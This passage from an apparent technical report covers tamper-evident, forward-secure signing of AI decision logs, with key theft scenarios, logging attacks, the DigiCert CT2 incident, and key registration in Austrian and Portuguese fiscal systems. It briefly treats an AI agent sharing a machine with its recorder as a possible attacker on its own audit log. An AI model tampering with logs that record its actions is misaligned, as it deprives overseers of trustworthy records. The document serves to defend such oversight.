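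The theft also makes the lender more believable if it disowns a genuine entry, such as applicant B's signed copy of e4. The thief still can't forge approvals that require the head of credit risk's separate key, or change a checkpoint that witnesses have already signed.

### A theft at 14:05

Suppose the log now receives several entries a minute. Witnesses sign a checkpoint at 14:00. At 14:05 an intruder takes over the recorder and copies the signing key. The lender notices at 16:00 and shuts the recorder down. The table compares an ordinary key, which the recorder uses for years, with keys that the recorder replaces every minute, erasing the old ones. "Credible" means the entry has not changed since the recorder wrote it.

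| Entries written | Ordinary key | New key every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 14:00 | Credible with an inclusion proof for the 14:00 checkpoint | Credible even without the proof |
| 14:00 to 14:05 | Not credible, because the thief can replace them | Credible if still there, but the thief can delete the newest |
| 14:05 to 16:00 | Not credible | Not credible |

The difference in the top row matters to applicant B, who may have kept only e4 and its signature. The theft of an ordinary key weakens every signature the lender has ever made as evidence, unless something else supports it. If the lender uses a new key every minute, the thief gets only the key for 14:05, which can't sign an entry from September.

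The thief can still delete entries with either kind of key. They could remove everything after 14:02 and continue signing with the key for 14:05. A reader would see three minutes without entries, but might assume nothing had happened in that time. If the recorder signed an entry every minute even when nothing had happened, the gap would expose the deletion.

Another witnessed checkpoint at 15:00 wouldn't make the later entries credible, because witnesses check only that the log has grown. The lender is better off if the thief has the key but doesn't control the recorder, because the recorder then keeps writing real entries and its 15:00 checkpoint will conflict with any forged one. Whichever checkpoint reaches the witnesses second fails the consistency check, which may alert the lender to the theft.

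If the lender's investigators can determine only that the theft happened after 13:00, the entries from 13:00 to 14:00 are also doubtful, because the intruder may have written them before the witnesses signed.

### An evolving secret

Forward security is the property that stealing today's signing key does not allow anyone to forge entries from earlier periods. Schneier and Kelsey achieve it with a secret that changes after every entry. The recorder starts by sharing a random value, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out the encryption that their design also includes, the recorder handles entry j like this:

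1. It adds the entry to a hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ).
2. It computes a tag with a MAC: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
3. It computes the next secret: Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aⱼ).
4. It erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after e4 finds A₅ in memory. Working back to A₄ would mean reversing the hash function, so the intruder can't compute a valid tag for an altered e4. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can calculate all the later secrets and check every tag. The protection has a small gap while the recorder is writing, because an intruder who arrives before step 4 gets A₄ and can change e4 as well.

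Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes two attacks on this design. One is truncation, in which an attacker deletes entries from the end of the log. It works because the remaining entries still have valid tags. Schneier and Kelsey protect a finished log with a closing entry, after which the recorder erases its last secret. But while the log is open, the trusted machine can't determine how many entries it should contain.

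Ma and Tsudik call the other one a delayed detection attack. Suppose the intruder, holding A₅, changes the threshold in e3 from 600 to 610 and recomputes the chain values Y₃ and Y₄. The old tags Z₃ and Z₄ no longer match, and the intruder can't replace them. But the intruder can use A₅ to write a new e5 with a valid tag over the altered chain. If an auditor reads the log on the recorder and asks the trusted machine to check only the latest tag, the machine will report that the tag is valid. The fraud is discovered when the trusted machine receives the entries and checks each tag separately, which could be weeks later.

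More frequent contact with outsiders reduces both problems. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that recorders put each other's latest chain values in their own logs, so an intruder would have to take over several machines to rewrite one history. In *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023), each device sends an outside notary the hash and time of every entry, along with a chain value that protects entries not yet sent. The notary needs to store only about 8 KB per device per hour, and can later narrow down tampering to less than a second.

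### Forward security that the public can check

Anyone who has A₀ can forge the log, as with any MAC key, so the lender can't publish A₀. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so that readers can check entries without being able to forge them. The recorder generates a batch of key pairs and publishes the verification keys. It signs each entry with the next signing key and then erases that key. It uses the last key in the batch to sign a list of the next batch's verification keys. A reader who trusts the first list can use these signatures to verify all the later ones.

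A recorder that changed keys every minute would need 1,440 verification keys a day. Ed25519 verification keys are 32 bytes each, so a day's keys would take up about 46 kB. The lender could instead publish one Merkle root over the day's keys and attach a proof of up to 11 hashes to each signature.

Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner removed the list altogether in *A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (1999). The verification key stays the same for the life of the scheme while the signing key evolves. In simplified form, with T periods, the mathematics is:

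- **Starting key:** a random number S₀, modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes that the signer then erases.
- **Update:** Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁² mod N, after which the signer erases Sⱼ₋₁.
- **Verification key:** N and U = S₀^(2^(T+1)) mod N.

Squaring a number modulo N is easy, but taking a square root is as hard as finding N's two prime factors. A thief with S₅ can therefore compute S₆ and all later values, but not S₄. Squaring Sⱼ a total of T + 1 − j times always gives U. A signature made in period j names the period and proves that the signer knows a number with this property, without revealing it, so a reader can check the signature with U. The actual scheme uses several of these numbers at once.

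All of these designs rely on erasing old keys. A nightly backup or a saved copy of a virtual machine could preserve an old key, and if the key evolves, a thief could calculate every later key from the old one. A lender that saved a copy of the recorder at 09:00 would have no forward security after 09:00 against anyone who found the copy.

Forward security protects the lender's log from thieves, but erasing keys doesn't protect readers from the lender, which generates the first key and can secretly keep it.

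### One signature for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik tried to stop truncation with a technique called forward-secure sequential aggregate authentication, or FssAgg. Each time the recorder signs an entry, it combines the new signature with the aggregate signature for the earlier entries, erases the individual signature and updates the key. The log then has a single signature, which is valid only for all the entries in their original order.

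An intruder who breaks in after entry e7 is signed finds a combined signature for e0 to e7. Removing e7 from it would require e7's own signature, which no longer exists. The intruder can keep the whole combined signature or start again from nothing, but can't remove just the last entries.

This makes checking a single entry slow, because a reader has to process the whole log. If the check fails, the reader learns that something is wrong but not which entry. The recorder could keep the individual signatures as well, but anyone could then merge the first few into a valid combined signature for a shorter log. Ma and Tsudik had to extend the scheme to prevent that.

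Other designs tried to reduce the computation and storage required. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) introduces a scheme called LogFAS and compares it with an earlier one, BAF. Signing with BAF takes little computation, but readers have to store key material for every entry from every recorder. LogFAS lets a reader check any number of entries with two long-term public keys and a small, fixed number of computationally intensive operations, but a central authority has to prepare a set of keys and tokens for each recorder in advance, and the recorder has to store them.

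Gunnar Hartung broke several of these schemes in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (2017), with two attacks on LogFAS and one on each of two versions of FssAgg. One of those versions is built on Bellare and Miner's signature scheme, but Hartung did not attack the original scheme. All the broken schemes had published security proofs, and Hartung found the mistakes in them.

Even a sound aggregate scheme would suit a public log poorly, because anyone who saved the version ending at e5 would also have its valid total and could still present that version as the complete log. Witnessed checkpoints handle truncation better and need only ordinary signatures, which cryptographers have studied for much longer.

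### Hiding tampering behind a crash

Computers hold new data in temporary memory before writing it to disk, so a crash or power cut can destroy the latest entries in even an honest lender's log, or leave them half-written. In a crash attack, which Erik-Oliver Blass and Guevara Noubir described in 2017, an intruder deletes the entries about the break-in and then crashes the machine so that the loss looks like an ordinary failure.

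In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) explain that the number of entries an attacker can affect by crashing the recorder depends on the size of its temporary memory. If that memory can hold 50 entries, an auditor has to treat the last 50 in the recovered file as unreliable and accept that another 50 may be missing. Forward security doesn't help because the crash can also damage the stored key, and the auditor then can't use the key's current value to tell how many entries the recorder had written.

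Blass and Noubir's defence, SLiC, encrypts the entries and stores them in a random order, so an intruder who sees the file once can't tell which ones to delete. Avizheh and colleagues showed that SLiC fails against an attacker who can choose what gets recorded and see the file after every new entry, because comparing successive versions reveals where each entry went. An AI agent that shares a machine with its recorder could be in this position. SLiC also makes searching very slow, because a reader has to recover the whole file first.

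Avizheh and colleagues leave the log entries readable and use two keys in protected memory. One changes with every entry and the other at random intervals. To roll the log back past a change in the second key, an attacker would need that key's old value, which the recorder has erased. The attacker could still remove entries written since the second key last changed, so using it makes a successful attack less likely but still possible.

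If a log has hourly witnessed checkpoints, a crash can hide at most the entries made since the last checkpoint. The lender could also require the recorder to write each entry to disk before the corresponding action takes effect, which would take the extra time that Das and colleagues measured.

### Tamper-evident system logs in 2025

An operating system can produce thousands of log entries a second, many more than a lender's decision log does. Conventional system loggers put each event in a queue and write it to disk a moment later. An attacker who gains full control before the write can edit the events in the queue. To prevent this, a recorder has to compute a tag and replace its key as soon as each event happens, and it was difficult for earlier systems to do this at busy times.

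In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) redesigned the recorder and its cryptography together. Their system, Nitro, runs inside the Linux kernel and gives each processor core its own key and running tag, so the cores don't wait for one another. Nitro periodically saves the running tag in encrypted form. An attacker who deletes the latest entries can't restore an old tag, because the key needed to decrypt it is gone. The saved tags also help an auditor find where tampering began.

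The table gives the share of entries that Nitro and other logging systems each lost across seven stress tests on a machine with 36 logical cores. QuickLog2 was the fastest tamper-evident system before Nitro. eAudit is a fast logger with no cryptographic protection, and eAudit-SEC is eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added.

| System | Entries lost | Protects against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 31% to 98% | Yes |
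| eAudit-SEC | 10% to 52% | Yes |
| eAudit | 0% to 4.9% | No |
| Nitro | 0% to 2.2% | Yes |

QuickLog2 increased the computing time of the tests by 16% to 895%. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs. In tuning trials, the settings Zhao and colleagues chose kept Nitro's average overhead on the stress tests below 32%, which is still noticeable on a busy server.

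The results for eAudit-SEC suggest that adding cryptography to an existing logger can make it lose many entries, even when the cryptography is fast. If a log loses half its entries under load, an attacker has a reason to overload it. Nitro's tags are MACs, so only an auditor with the starting secret can check them. An operator who wanted a public log would also have to sign checkpoints.

### Keys in hardware

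A hardware security module is a device that generates a signing key, keeps it inside, and returns signatures on request. Many phones and laptops contain a simpler chip with the same purpose. In the 14:05 example, the intruder could not copy the key from such a device but could send it forged entries until 16:00. The device would sign them because it has no way to check whether a loan decision is real.

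The main benefit is that the intruder can't sign anything more once the lender cuts off access at 16:00, whereas a copied key would keep working until every reader had learned to reject it. The intruder could still have collected signatures to use later, such as one on an approval dated next March. A stricter device would add the time from its own clock and a counter that only goes up, and refuse to sign two entries for the same position. This would stop the intruder from backdating or replacing entries, but not from adding new false ones.

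The device should accept requests only from the recorder, with credentials that an AI agent can't reach.

Yavuz and colleagues doubt that operators can count on tamper-resistant hardware being available everywhere or free of bugs. That objection is strongest for cheap sensors. A lender can afford a hardware module for one recorder, but the module could still have a bug, which is a reason to combine it with witnesses and forward security.

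### The DigiCert key

In May 2020 DigiCert had to decide which entries to trust in CT2, one of its public certificate logs, because the log's signing key may have been stolen. DigiCert managed the log's servers with a tool called Salt. A newly disclosed flaw let anyone who could reach Salt's central server give it commands without logging in. CT2's Salt server was open to the internet, and an attacker got in on 2 May.

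Rowley (2020) reported the break-in for DigiCert the next day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The attacker had been running other services on the machines and didn't seem to realise that the signing key was within reach. But the attacker could have requested the key from the central server, and DigiCert couldn't prove that this hadn't happened, so it assumed that the attacker had the key.

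Rowley put the break-in at about 7 p.m. but advised distrusting everything after 17:00:02, the time of the last checkpoint known to be good. No checkpoint from before the break-in supported the log's promises to include certificates if it made them after that time. The 14:00 checkpoint is the boundary for an ordinary key for the same reason.

That boundary had weaknesses. DigiCert didn't publish the 17:00:02 checkpoint until 5 a.m. the next day, after the break-in, so outsiders had to trust its account of when it signed. Rowley gave the times in Mountain Standard Time, while DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) gave the cut-off as 5 p.m. Mountain Daylight Time, which is an hour earlier. Recording log times in UTC avoids this confusion.

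Chrome chose a later cut-off, just after midnight UTC on 4 May, by which time the log had stopped accepting certificates. For about a day before then, an attacker might have had the key while Chrome still counted the log's promises towards its requirements. When a reader of the mailing list asked about this gap, O'Brien (2020) replied for Chrome in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that an earlier date would have broken valid certificates without protecting users. Chrome already required each certificate to have a promise from another log that was still in good standing.

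A lender with one log has no such second source, so it couldn't settle a day of doubtful entries unless witnesses or customers held copies. If CT2's key had been in a hardware device that couldn't export it, DigiCert would have known that nobody had copied the key, but would still have had to find out what the attacker had made the device sign.

### When an algorithm fails

Breaking a signature algorithm has wider effects than stealing a key. The worst kind of break lets an attacker calculate the signing key from the verification key, which is public. Every log, witness and timestamping service that uses the algorithm is then exposed at once. Erasing old signing keys doesn't help, because the attacker can calculate them from the old verification keys.

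On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and said that the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind the affected cryptography while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

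Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as strong evidence that a general collapse of cryptography is not imminent. A log operator can't tell from that statement whether the log's signature algorithm is affected.

The NSA also published a list of algorithms for operators of sensitive government networks to remove, including some used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't describe these algorithms as broken, and that they were never approved for such networks. The list is therefore not good evidence of what the companies found. A US executive order from June 2026 already required the most important government systems to switch to post-quantum signatures by 2031.

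In November, Anthropic published separate research on the new standards themselves. The security of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a faster quantum attack on lattices with a special structure like the one ML-DSA uses. But in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers concluded that the attack is far slower than existing ones at the sizes in use. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest version of ML-DSA.

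The attack gains its advantage only when the structured parts of the lattice grow extremely large. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that their size in ML-DSA is 256. Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to cause harm. CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. All three recommendations suit a log that people may need to check in twenty years.

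### How old logs survive

Once a signature algorithm is broken, a signature made with it proves nothing by itself, because someone could have forged it after the break. It is still good evidence if something else shows that it existed before anyone could forge it.

**Renewed timestamps** let readers trust old signatures after the signing algorithm is broken. Suppose the lender signed its 2026 log with an algorithm that begins to look weak. In March 2027 it collects the last checkpoint, the witnesses' signatures and the verification keys, and has a timestamping service sign a hash of them all with a newer algorithm. If the old algorithm fails in 2029, a reader in 2035 can still conclude that the old signatures existed in March 2027, when nobody could forge them. One renewal covers every entry under the checkpoint. The lender has to renew the timestamp again before the newer algorithm fails.

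Renewal works only if it comes before the break, and the date of a break may be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses "in recent months" and are not publishing the exact timing. Someone else could have found them earlier and kept quiet. An operator should renew at the first serious doubts instead of waiting for a published attack.

Renewal must be more thorough when the hash function is weak. *Evidence Record Syntax* (2007), an internet standard by Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, requires the archive to hash the original data again with a new function, because the old hashes no longer reliably identify the data. The lender could do this only for entries whose content it still had.

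If the recorder signs each entry from the start with two different kinds of algorithm, such as Ed25519 and ML-DSA, a forger has to break both. This works only if readers require both signatures, because an attacker who has broken one algorithm could otherwise leave out the other signature.

**Hash-based signatures** rely on hash functions instead of the mathematical problems behind the other schemes. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, the signer creates two secret random numbers for each bit of the message's hash and publishes their hashes. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. A reader hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the published list. Each set of numbers can safely sign only one message, so SLH-DSA, the US standard, organises a vast number of one-time keys in trees under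 a single verification key.

A log already depends on a hash function for its chain and its Merkle tree. The security of SLH-DSA also depends only on hash functions, so signing the log with it adds no new mathematical assumption. This makes SLH-DSA attractive for records that must last, but it signs slowly and its signatures are large.

### The storage cost

The table gives the storage for signatures alone in a log with a million entries a day.

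| Scheme | Bytes per signature | Signing every entry, per day | Signing every entry, per year | One checkpoint an hour, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 | 64 MB | 23 GB | 1.5 kB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2.4 GB | 883 GB | 58 kB |
| Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44 | 2,484 | 2.5 GB | 907 GB | 60 kB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 7.9 GB | 2.9 TB | 189 kB |

ML-DSA-44 is the smallest version. CIRG advises using the highest level, which would mean ML-DSA-87, with 4,627 bytes per signature and 4.6 GB a day. A large company could store any of these amounts, but each witness, regulator and member of the public who keeps a full copy would have to store the same amount.

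Signing each entry with Ed25519 and each hourly checkpoint with both Ed25519 and SLH-DSA takes less space, about 64.2 MB a day. If Ed25519 were broken, the hash-based SLH-DSA signatures would still protect every entry under an existing checkpoint, and only entries from the last hour would be exposed. As well as e4, the lender should send applicant B the inclusion proof and the checkpoint as soon as the checkpoint is ready.

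## Getting the verification keys to the regulator

Applicant B's proof and checkpoint are useful only to someone who has the lender's real verification key. The key isn't secret, and the lender can publish it anywhere, but a regulator who mistakes a forger's key for it will accept the forger's log without seeing an error.

### A forged log that passes every check

Suppose the lender publishes its log and its verification key on the same website, and the regulator downloads both. An intruder who takes over the website can forge the log without stealing the signing key:

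1. Generate a new key pair, sk′ and vk′.
2. Copy the log, change the threshold in e3 to 500, recompute the hashes, and sign every entry and a new checkpoint with sk′.
3. Replace the log and the key on the website with the forged log and vk′.

The regulator runs Verify(vk′, e3, s′), where s′ is the forged signature, and the result is "valid". An encrypted connection doesn't help, because it protects data in transit, and the server itself is now sending the forgery. The lender could also do this itself by publishing a rewritten log in November with a new key and claiming it had never used another. A regulator who already had the real key would immediately see the signature on e3 fail.

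*Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) defines a standard web address where log services can publish the keys that verify their receipts. This makes the keys easy to find, but whoever controls the website can replace them. In the SCITT architecture, Birkholz and colleagues identify a log service by a public key that readers must already know. A reader who fetches a key from the web address should confirm it some other way before relying on it.

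### Registering a key

The lender and its regulator can prevent the substitution by registering the key before the first entry:

1. The recorder generates the key pair and keeps the signing key inside.
2. The regulator sends a random number, and the recorder signs it.
3. An official confirms the key's fingerprint with the lender over a second channel, such as a phone call.
4. The regulator records which operator, system and log the key belongs to, and its start date.
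5. The regulator adds the key to a public list and signs the list.

If a supplier generated the key on a laptop and copied it to the recorder, a copy might remain on the laptop. The lender could then blame the supplier for any awkward entry.

Signing the random number c proves possession, meaning that the recorder has the signing key that matches the verification key. The recorder returns:

p = Sign(sk, "key registration" ‖ L ‖ Hash(vk) ‖ c)

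Here L is the log's identity. The regulator checks p with vk. Because c is new, nobody can reuse an old answer. Without this step, another company could register the lender's public key as its own. The list would then show two owners for the same key, which would give the lender an excuse to disown entries.

The signed message includes the label "key registration" because a recorder should never sign a number chosen by someone else by itself. Without the label, someone posing as the regulator could send the bytes of a false log entry as the "random" number and get back a valid signature on that entry.

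A phone call to compare fingerprints exposes an intruder between the lender and the regulator, who could pass proof of possession by sending vk′ and signing the challenge with sk′. The fingerprint is the hash of the verification key, 64 hexadecimal characters long with SHA-256. The official calls a number from the lender's licence application, not from the email that delivered the key, and the lender's staff read the fingerprint aloud from the recorder's screen. They need to compare every character, because an intruder could match the first eight by generating about 4.3 billion key pairs, which an ordinary computer could do in days.

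The regulator's list needs a version number and a date. An attacker who can't forge the list could still send a reader an old copy from before a key was revoked, so readers should reject a list that is more than, say, a day old. Readers still need a trustworthy way to get the regulator's own verification key, but that one key lets them check the keys of every operator, and it can be printed in an official gazette and built into checking software.

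### Cash registers in Austria

Since April 2017, Austria has required signed, chained receipts to stop businesses from deleting cash sales. Under the tax code, as published by JUSLINE, a business needs an electronic till once its annual sales reach €15,000 and more than €7,500 of that is in cash. Card payments count as cash.

The Austrian finance ministry's *Cash Register Security Regulation* (BMF, 2015) specifies what each signature covers: the till's number, the receipt number, the date and time, the amounts at each tax rate, an encrypted running total of sales, the serial number of the signing certificate, and a value derived from the previous signature, which links every sale into a signed hash chain.

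BMF's *Handbuch Registrierkassen in FinanzOnline* (2021) describes how a business registers a till with the ministry. The procedure covers most of the steps above:

| Step | Austrian procedure |
|---|---|
| Generate the key | The business gets a signature card or hardware module from an approved certificate issuer |
| Prove possession | The till signs a "start receipt" for €0, and the ministry checks it |
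| Confirm the key | The ministry looks up the certificate in the issuer's directory |
| Bind it to an owner | The certificate contains the business's tax reference number |
| Publish it | The ministry keeps an internal database |

The business sends the ministry only the certificate's serial number, so it can't submit a key it made itself. The ministry accepts the registration only if the issuer is on a public list of trusted issuers and the issuer's directory shows that certificate for that business.

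The start receipt is weaker than a random challenge because the till determines its contents. BMF's *Registrierkassensicherheitsverordnung* (2015), a German draft of the regulation, makes up for this by letting inspectors demand a fresh €0 receipt at any time. Inspectors can also demand the till's log for any period. The exported log contains its own signing certificate, but an inspector must check that certificate against the ministry's database, because trusting the copy in the file would allow the same substitution as on the lender's website.

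Businesses also have a reason to finish the process. If a business's start receipt passes the check, its cash records are legally presumed to be in order, according to BMF's *Erläuterungen zur Registrierkassensicherheitsverordnung* (2015), the draft's explanatory notes.

### What the Austrian system can miss

In March 2026, members of the Austrian parliament asked the finance minister about tampering with tills through virtual machines and snapshots. A snapshot is a saved copy of a computer's entire state. A café could take a snapshot of its till after receipt 500, make twenty sales, and restore the snapshot. The next customer would get a second receipt 501, and the till's log would have no record of the twenty sales, but every signature would be valid. The signature card can't prevent this if it signs whatever the till sends, including the receipt number and the running total. A signing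 device with its own counter could prevent it, because it would not sign number 501 twice.

A customer's receipt exposes the fraud only if it reaches someone who can compare it with the till's log. Marterbauer (2026), the minister, was therefore too confident in replying that the signed chain, together with customers' duty to take their receipts out of the shop, ensures that any manipulation is discovered. The ministry has an app for checking receipts, but as of 2021 it required a code that only the business that issued the receipt could get. An inspector could buy a coffee, keep the receipt and look for it in the log later.

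The business must also have the last receipt of each year checked, which gives the ministry roughly one checkpoint a year. Before that check, whoever controls the till and card could sign a new version of the year's sales, and only receipts that other people hold would contradict it. For some hardware modules, the draft notes drop the usual requirement that the owner have sole control of the key, on the grounds that the chain makes sole control unimportant for security. That reasoning is weak, because a chain doesn't stop anyone who can use the signing key from altering an entry and re-signing all the later ones.

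The enforcement figures are weak evidence of how much fraud the signatures catch. Marterbauer reports 13,290 checks in 2025, down from 34,506 in 2019. The rules apply to about 400,000 businesses, so if each check in 2025 was of a different business, inspectors reached about one in 30. The authorities imposed 635 penalties in 2025, totalling €890,070, up from 247 penalties in 2020. The members of parliament had asked how many violations were formal errors, technical faults and proven manipulation, but the minister's answer sorts the penalties by legal provision and doesn't give a count of proven manipulation.

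Marterbauer also confirmed that Austria doesn't require independent testing of till software and has no plans to. A regulator that registers keys for AI logs without examining the recorders would similarly know whose recorder signed an entry, but not whether the recorder could be rolled back.

### Invoicing software in Portugal

Portugal registers the key of the company that makes the invoicing software. According to AICCOPN's *Regras de Faturação* (2025), a guide from a Portuguese construction-industry association, businesses with a turnover above €50,000 in the previous year must use certified software. This software signs each invoice together with the signature of the previous invoice in the same series.

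Under *Portaria n.º 363/2010* (2010), from the Portuguese tax authority (Autoridade Tributária e Aduaneira), only the software maker may know the private key. The maker must send the authority the public key before selling the program. The program must not have any function that can change tax data without leaving evidence.

This arrangement keeps the key away from the taxpayer, who has the strongest reason to rewrite old invoices, whereas in Austria the business has the signature card. But a Portuguese program that signs invoices on the taxpayer's computer needs the private key there, so every copy of the program contains it in some form. Anyone who extracts the key from one copy could sign invoices for any business that uses the same software. The signature also identifies only the program, so other records have to show which business issued the invoice.

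For an AI log, the equivalent would be a recorder whose supplier holds the key and signs entries on its own servers. The lender could not then re-sign old entries without the supplier's help, though it could still send false ones.

### Replacing and revoking keys

A key might last a year or two. To replace it on schedule, the lender writes a replacement notice m with the log's identity, the position of the first entry that the new key will sign, and the fingerprints of both keys. Both keys sign it:

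s_old = Sign(sk₁, m) and s_new = Sign(sk₂, m)

The old key's signature on the key-change notice shows that the signer had the old key, and the new key's signature proves that the signer had the new one. The lender logs the notice and sends it to the regulator, who confirms the new key's fingerprint by phone because a thief with the old key could have written the same notice. The recorder then erases the old signing key.

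In Portugal, a software maker must file a declaration and upload the new public key before changing keys (Autoridade Tributária e Aduaneira, *Ofício Circulado 50001/2013*, 2013). Each invoice is stored with the version number of its key, so an auditor knows which key to use.

In an emergency, the old key's signature can't prove who is asking once a thief has the key. The lender needs another form of proof, such as a recovery key that it registered at the start and has kept offline. The revocation notice should state when the lender last trusted the key, when it discovered the problem and why it is revoking the key. The regulator adds the time it received the notice.

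After a planned replacement in March 2027 and a theft in June, the lender's part of the regulator's list might look like this:

| Key | Valid from | Valid until | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 August 2026, 09:00 | 1 March 2027, 00:00 | Retired |
| 2 | 1 March 2027, 00:00 | 9 June 2027, 14:00 | Revoked at 16:20 after a theft |
| 3 | 9 June 2027, 17:30 | – | In use |

A thief can backdate entries, so readers should accept entries signed with key 2 only if they are included in a checkpoint that witnesses signed no later than 14:00.

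The lender could also cheat by stating a false time. It could claim that the theft happened on 14 September, the day before e3, to disown e3 and everything after it. The regulator should therefore demand evidence if the stated time is long before the notice, and record both the stated time and the time of the notice.

Some proposals cannot record this distinction. Hood's entry for revoking an AI agent's identity has a reason and the time when the platform issued the statement, but no field for when the problem began. Austria's form has fields for the reason and the start of an outage, with the minutes preset to 00 in case the business doesn't know the exact time. A business has a week to report an outage that lasts more than 48 hours, which may be acceptable for a broken card but is much too slow for a stolen key.

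While a card is out of order and no other till is available, the draft regulation requires the till to print "security device failed" in place of the signature. Afterwards, the till signs a summary of all the affected receipts. The lender's recorder could do the same between 14:00 and 17:30, so the lender would not have to stop making loan decisions or leave them out of the log. The summary would show only what the recorder had stored by 17:30.

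#### A mass replacement in 2025

Replacing keys can take years, even when it is urgent. Some Austrian signature cards use a chip affected by EUCLeak, a flaw that can let someone with physical access extract the signing key. For a till, that person is often the taxpayer. WKO's *Ablauf der Bescheinigung für RKSV Signaturkarten* (2025), a notice from Austria's economic chamber, reported that a French certification body would not renew the chip's approval, so cards of one type would no longer meet the legal requirements from 7 June 2025.

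The notice is dated 12 May, less than four weeks earlier, and the new cards were not yet available. Businesses have to register the new card and retire the old one, but the authorities gave them until May 2027, so they can keep signing for almost two years with cards that no longer meet the standard. An AI log operator could avoid such a delay by registering a spare key in advance, on hardware from a different manufacturer.

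#### Keeping old keys

The lender will still need key 1 if someone disputes a 2026 refusal in 2035. Verification keys are small, so the regulator can keep them for as long as anyone keeps the logs. It must also keep each key's dates and status, because the key alone doesn't show whether it was retired or revoked.

Birkholz and colleagues recommend that log services keep retired keys available for as long as anyone may need to check a receipt. They also advise receipt holders to save the key themselves. If the service has retired a key, the holder can ask for a new receipt for the same entry, signed with a current key, but only while the service still exists.

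### When the operator is sold or closes

A company that buys the lender shouldn't take over its signing key, because readers then couldn't tell which company had signed an entry. Instead, the lender writes a closing entry, gets witnesses to sign a final checkpoint, and erases the key. The buyer registers its own key and starts a new log whose first entry contains the old log's final root. The regulator's list shows when responsibility passed from the lender to the buyer.

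Austria's draft regulation similarly requires a closing receipt for €0 when a business retires a till as planned. The certificate contains the old owner's tax reference number, so a new owner needs a different certificate.

A bankrupt lender may have no staff left to write a closing entry, and its servers may be sold with the signing key still on them. The regulator can at least give the key an end date on its list, so that readers reject anything the servers' new owner signs. A valid key is of little use if the log has disappeared, so the regulator could require operators to deposit copies with an archive while they are still in business.

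### Four ways to vouch for a key

Direct registration suits a regulator with a few hundred operators, since officials can phone each one. If there are hundreds of thousands of operators, or the logs have readers in many countries, other methods can supplement it.

| Method | What it establishes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct registration | The regulator confirmed the key with the operator | An official makes a mistake or takes a bribe |
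| Certificate from an authority | An issuer checked the owner's identity | Any accepted issuer can certify a false key |
| Public append-only directory | Everyone can see which keys are listed for an operator | Nobody notices a false key in time |
| Hardware attestation | A certain type of device generated the key and holds it | The device has a flaw, or belongs to someone else |

**Certificates** let the regulator rely on identity checks by others, as Austria does. The regulator can also issue certificates itself. *Certificados Digitais*, from Portugal's Autoridade Tributária e Aduaneira, describes how a business logs in to the tax portal, submits a certificate request and gets the certificate by email. A regulator that relies on outside issuers has to keep up with their lists and software. Fiscal Requirements, a trade publication, reported that the EU would change the format of its list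 of trusted issuers in May 2025, including how the list is signed. A regulator whose software can't read the new format can't tell which issuers are still approved.

**A public directory** is itself a signed append-only log in which each entry links a key to an operator. The lender can watch the directory for keys listed under its name that it never registered, much as website owners watch certificate logs. The directory doesn't prevent false registrations. It also needs witnesses so that the lender and the regulator see the same keys.

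A **hardware attestation** is a signed statement that a device generated a particular signing key and won't export it. The device signs the statement with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is evidence that nobody has copied the signing key. It doesn't identify the owner, so an attacker could buy the same model and get an equally valid attestation. EUCLeak also showed that a chip can lose its approval after years of use.

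Direct registration is the best choice for a lender with one recorder, along with an attestation to show where the key is kept and a public directory to reveal any second key. Certificates become worthwhile when there are too many operators for the regulator to phone each one.

### One key or many

An operator with 200 recorders could put the same signing key in all of them. Registration would be simple, but a thief who broke into one recorder could forge entries from all 200. After a theft, the operator would have to replace the key everywhere at once, and nobody could tell from a signature which recorder had made it.

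If each recorder has its own key, the operator can revoke one key and leave the other 199 recorders running. The regulator then has 200 keys to manage, but the operator can take on most of that work by registering a master key directly with the regulator, keeping it offline, and using it to sign a short certificate for each recorder's key. The operator should publish all of these certificates. Otherwise, it could secretly certify an extra recorder and use it to write a second log.

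Austria allows several tills to share one signing device, as long as each till has its own number and the signature covers that number. Businesses that share a till must each have their own certificate and log. The same arrangement works for AI systems if each operator has its own key and components that share a key have their own signed identifiers.

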